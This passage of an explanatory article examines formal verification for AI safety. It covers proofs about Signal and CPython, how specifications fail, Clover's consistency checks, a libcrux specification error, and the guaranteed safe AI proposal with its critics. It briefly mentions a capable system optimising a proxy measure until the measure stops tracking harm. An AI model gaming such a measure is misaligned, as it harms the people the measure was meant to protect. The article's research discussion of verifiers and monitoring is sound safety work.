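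These properties are much closer than the absence of crashes to what users want from a messenger. But the proofs assume that the underlying cryptography is unbreakable, and they don't cover memory safety, five other modules of Signal's library, or the app built around the library. A memory fault elsewhere in the app could still expose the keys. The Anthropic project covered memory safety but not secrecy, so neither result would replace the other, even if both applied to the same code.

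The Signal project also allows a rough check of &Truth's first figure. Five people worked on it for four weeks, or at most 20 person-weeks. The usual comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took around 20 person-years to verify, about 50 times as long. This makes a 100-fold gain from AI look plausible, although the two projects proved different things, and DeepMind built on earlier verification of Signal. Google did not disclose the computing cost. Neither project provides evidence about &Truth's second factor of 100. Swarat Chaudhuri, who worked on AlphaProof Code and co-wrote the CSLib paper, said of the work that "there is a long distance to go".

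Both groups proved properties of compiled machine code, which is what a processor runs, whereas other projects prove properties of a copy of the program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite parts of CPython, the standard program for running Python code, function by function in Lean. Each copy was tested against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before the agents tried to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work, and 4,071 functions have passed, covering 16% of CPython. Lean's kernel checked 18,898 theorems and lemmas about the copies, but only testing supports the claim that the copies match the original C code. If the tests missed a difference, every theorem would still be true of the copies, but some would not apply to Python itself. The project was still worthwhile because it produced 418 bug reports, about 55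 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

### The code is proved and the model is not

The ACAS Xu work proved properties of the neural network itself. The network's weights appeared in the formula, so a larger network made the problem harder. Barrett's newer approach avoids this scaling problem by having a language model write a proof about code. The model's weights don't appear in the theorem, and the difficulty of checking depends on the code and the proof, so using a model with a trillion parameters doesn't make checking harder than using a small one.

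Verifying code written by a language model guarantees something about the code rather than the model. A proof that a library never crashes would hold even if the model that wrote the library were unreliable or hostile, because the kernel checked the proof. For the same reason, the proof is no evidence that the model is reliable or friendly. It also doesn't cover the next program the model writes, the advice it gives a user, or what it does as an agent with access to somebody's computer. Such an agent could use a fully verified file library to delete the wrong files, and the library would still meet its specification.

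## Whether a specification can capture safety for a whole AI system

To stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, someone would have to define "wrong". A list of protected folders is easy to write, and a proof could guarantee that the agent never touches them. But the user may also care about an unlabelled file on the desktop, outside those folders. Barrett's allies and critics mostly agree that proofs about well-defined software are worth having. They disagree about how much of what people mean by safety can be specified precisely, and whether a guarantee could cover a whole AI system acting in the world.

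### How specifications fail

Suppose the specification for a sorting program says that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. An engineer might add that the output must contain every value in the input and no others. That still isn't enough, since a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 has lost an element and passes. The engineer has to count:

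- For any two positions *i* < *j*, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].
- Every value occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

For a list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions. For customer records sorted by age, two 40-year-olds could still come out in either order, so anyone who wants to keep their original order has to specify it.

An engineer can finish this specification because lists, numbers and order are mathematical objects. "Recognise a pedestrian" is different because the input is an array of numbers, but whether it shows a pedestrian depends on what was in front of the camera. Someone has to decide whether a reflection in a shop window, a life-size photograph on a bus or a person almost hidden behind a van counts as a pedestrian. An engineer could define a pedestrian as whatever a panel of people, or a second network, labels as one. A proof would then show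 that the network being verified agrees with those labels, including any wrong ones.

In *Talking with Verifiers* (2026), Elboher, Peleg, Katz and colleagues tried to automate part of this step. A user types a requirement such as "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". A language model picks out the object and the operation, a detector finds the beak in one photograph, and a program writes an ordinary local robustness query about those pixels. The language models named the right object in 85% to 98% of the bird cases, but the best single detector setting found it in only 55%. If the detector draws its box around a wing, the verifier can still return a valid proof about the wing, so the system asks the user to approve the box before verification. The same step worked every time on a table of credit applicants, because age is a column in the table.

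"Do no harm" is even harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. They consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. An easier measure that is usually correlated with harm, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for that measure.

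Harm is hard to rule out even when a program interacts only with other computers. A program that sends ordinary requests to other people's servers might trigger a fault that nobody has discovered. Proving that it never will would require a model of all those servers, including their unknown faults.

### What Clover checks

Barrett has worked on the specification problem for code. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), with Barrett as the last of four authors, describes writing the specification as an apparent "showstopper" for automatically verifying generated code. Tools can already translate a program into logic and often find the proof, but an expert usually has to say what the program should do.

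The Clover paper proposes that a language model produce code together with formal annotations (the specification) and a plain-language description. Clover then compares each of the three with the other two, in both directions. The paper uses GPT-4 as the model and Dafny as the verifier.

| Starting from | Compared with | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Annotations | Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations |
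| Annotations | Code | GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations, and both versions must give the same outputs on a set of inputs |
| Annotations | Description | GPT-4 writes a new description and judges whether it means the same as the old one |
| Description | Annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations, and Dafny must prove them equivalent to the old ones |
| Description | Code | GPT-4 writes new code, and the outputs must match |
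| Code | Description | GPT-4 writes a new description and judges whether it means the same |

Rebuilding the code from the annotations would expose the weak sorting specification. If the annotations say only that the output must be in ascending order, nothing in them requires a model to keep the input's elements, so the program it writes would probably give different outputs from the original. The group hid the function's name in this check because a name like "sort" would reveal what the function does.

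On a set of textbook-level programs the group wrote for the test, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and rejected every deliberately incorrect one. On an existing collection of human-written programs, it accepted 89% of the correct ones and found six that were wrong. These are good results for a filter, but they don't prove that the annotations mean what the user wanted. Only the two checks that rely on Dafny are exact. The others depend on sampled inputs or GPT-4's judgement, and both would have more chances to miss a difference in larger programs.

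Clover also assumes that somebody has already written a precise description of what they want. Suppose a hospital wants a program that warns when a patient exceeds the daily limit for a drug, but someone describes it as warning when any single dose exceeds that limit. If the code and annotations follow this description, all six checks can pass because the code, annotations and description agree with each other. A patient who takes three doses of half the limit would then get one and a half times the daily maximum without a warning.

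Barrett's company, &Truth, uses the phrase "specification factory", which suggests producing specifications in bulk. It makes sense to work on this now that language models can write millions of lines of proofs. But if the specifications were for a hospital, someone who knows how it gives out drugs would still have to read them.

### A wrong formula in verified cryptography

Experts also get specifications wrong even when they have an exact public standard to follow. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM in libcrux, an open-source library from the company Cryspen. ML-KEM is a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers.

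One error concerns rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand a stored value *y*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329/2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. A programmer does this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

(3,329 × *y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*

The specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With *d* = 4 and *y* = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. With the same *d*, a stored zero becomes 104 when it should stay zero.

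The code was correct, but the formula in the specification had been wrong since August 2024 because somebody had copied the wrong constant. Nobody noticed because the build settings accepted the proof connecting the code to the specification without checking it. A real attempt at that proof should have failed, since correct code doesn't match a wrong formula. If the code had contained the same mistake, however, the proof could have succeeded.

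Symbolic Software presented its findings as a response to a statement by Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, that answered earlier bug reports. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code and that he would be very interested to see one that verification should have caught. He acknowledged that HACL\*, an older library he worked on that is used in Firefox and Linux, had errors in its specifications twice in nine years. More often, users found faults in the small unverified parts around the proofs.

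The two companies are in an open and rather bitter dispute, but anyone can check the rounding error by hand. The wider record supports Bhargavan's point about where faults tend to be. In *Verification Theatre*, the paper behind Symbolic Software's campaign, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code.

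### What guaranteed safe AI would require

The 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI applies the same reasoning to a system's effects on the world. It proposes a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

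Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present state of AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They rank possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
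| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 5: an automated search for failures that also looks at the system's internal states | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

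They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. The spacecraft docking proof would rank 9 for its verifier but only 3 for its specification, which covers a speed limit and arrival at the target. A proof that a household robot meets a poor definition of harm would have the same weakness, with more serious consequences.

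The paper argues that a whole system can be easier to specify than one of its parts, which helps with the pedestrian problem. Nobody can define which pixels show a pedestrian, but a world model can express "the car never hits a person" in terms of positions and speeds. The proof would still depend on the detector's measured miss rate, so it would give an upper limit on the probability of a collision.

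The paper acknowledges that people are the hardest thing to model. It suggests that the world model could list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe in every case. This avoids false predictions, but it can make the system useless. If any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car may have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

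Errors in the world model also accumulate. In a simple case the paper describes, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A proof covering *n* steps then justifies believing that the system will stay safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If a car makes ten decisions a second and the chance of a model error is at most one in a million per step, the guarantee is about 96% for one hour and about 75% for an eight-hour day of 288,000 steps. The car may be far safer than the proof shows, since most modelling errors won't cause a crash. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems for limited periods, monitoring them for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

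### Two critics and the replies to them

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson compares guaranteed safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Those models are useful approximations, but he thinks proponents of guaranteed safe AI expect far more when they attach a formal specification to such a model and hope for very strong proofs. He points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to reason from.

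Some supporters answer that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life. That may be true, but nobody can calculate from particle physics how a human body will react to a drug. Scientists use different approximations for different problems and correct them by measurement.

A better answer from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second argument is weaker, because a model good enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may still leave out other serious ways of causing harm, and a guarantee needs a model that includes them all.

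Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library and whom the paper thanks for feedback, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but he thinks many papers promise too much. He first objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. The network verification results support this. However, guaranteed safe AI doesn't require proofs about the weights. The verifier could check each output before it takes effect and block any it can't show to be safe.

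That reply leads to his main objection, that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This specification is far more realistic because it can list the forbidden sequences, but it would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to forbid.

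Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software tools could replace general AI. He expects machine learning to outperform ordinary software at many tasks, and he thinks a tool can easily become an agent. A user can ask the tool for the best next action, send the answer to a robot and repeat. A verifier could check every command, but it would need a model of how the robot's actions affect the people around it. This safeguard therefore depends on solving the problem he raised about world models.

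On current evidence, the critics are right about general-purpose systems, and the paper is right that narrower guarantees are useful well before anyone can prove such a system safe. Funders seem to be pursuing these narrower guarantees. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its 2026 call is for teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). One funded project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that serves language models to users, so that one customer's queries can't leak to another on the same processor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise says that formal verification can't eliminate all risks but can secure "substantial portions of vulnerable components".

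Such proofs can still contribute to an argument about the whole system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification and expert judgement as two kinds of evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Where Barrett stands

Barrett is one of nine contributing authors on the guaranteed safe AI paper, which places him among its supporters but not its main writers. The paper lists Dalrymple and Skalse as lead authors and six others as core authors.

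In a Future of Life Institute statement, Barrett calls for "understanding, decomposing, and explaining" complex AI systems. He believes techniques for doing so will be crucial for mitigating existential risk, which he says is one of the aspects of safety that Stanford University's center cares about. These techniques need not involve proofs, since people can also take a system apart to test it or to find out why it failed.

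The panel at Y Combinator's Paper Club in October 2026 discussed a board to investigate AI accidents and layered defences, meaning several safeguards that can each catch what another misses. Both ideas account for failures that get past any single safeguard, including a proof.

Barrett does not seem to have said publicly, speaking only for himself, whether a quantitative guarantee is achievable for a whole general-purpose AI system. He also does not seem to have said what world model he would trust for such a guarantee, or how low a probability of harm it would have to establish.
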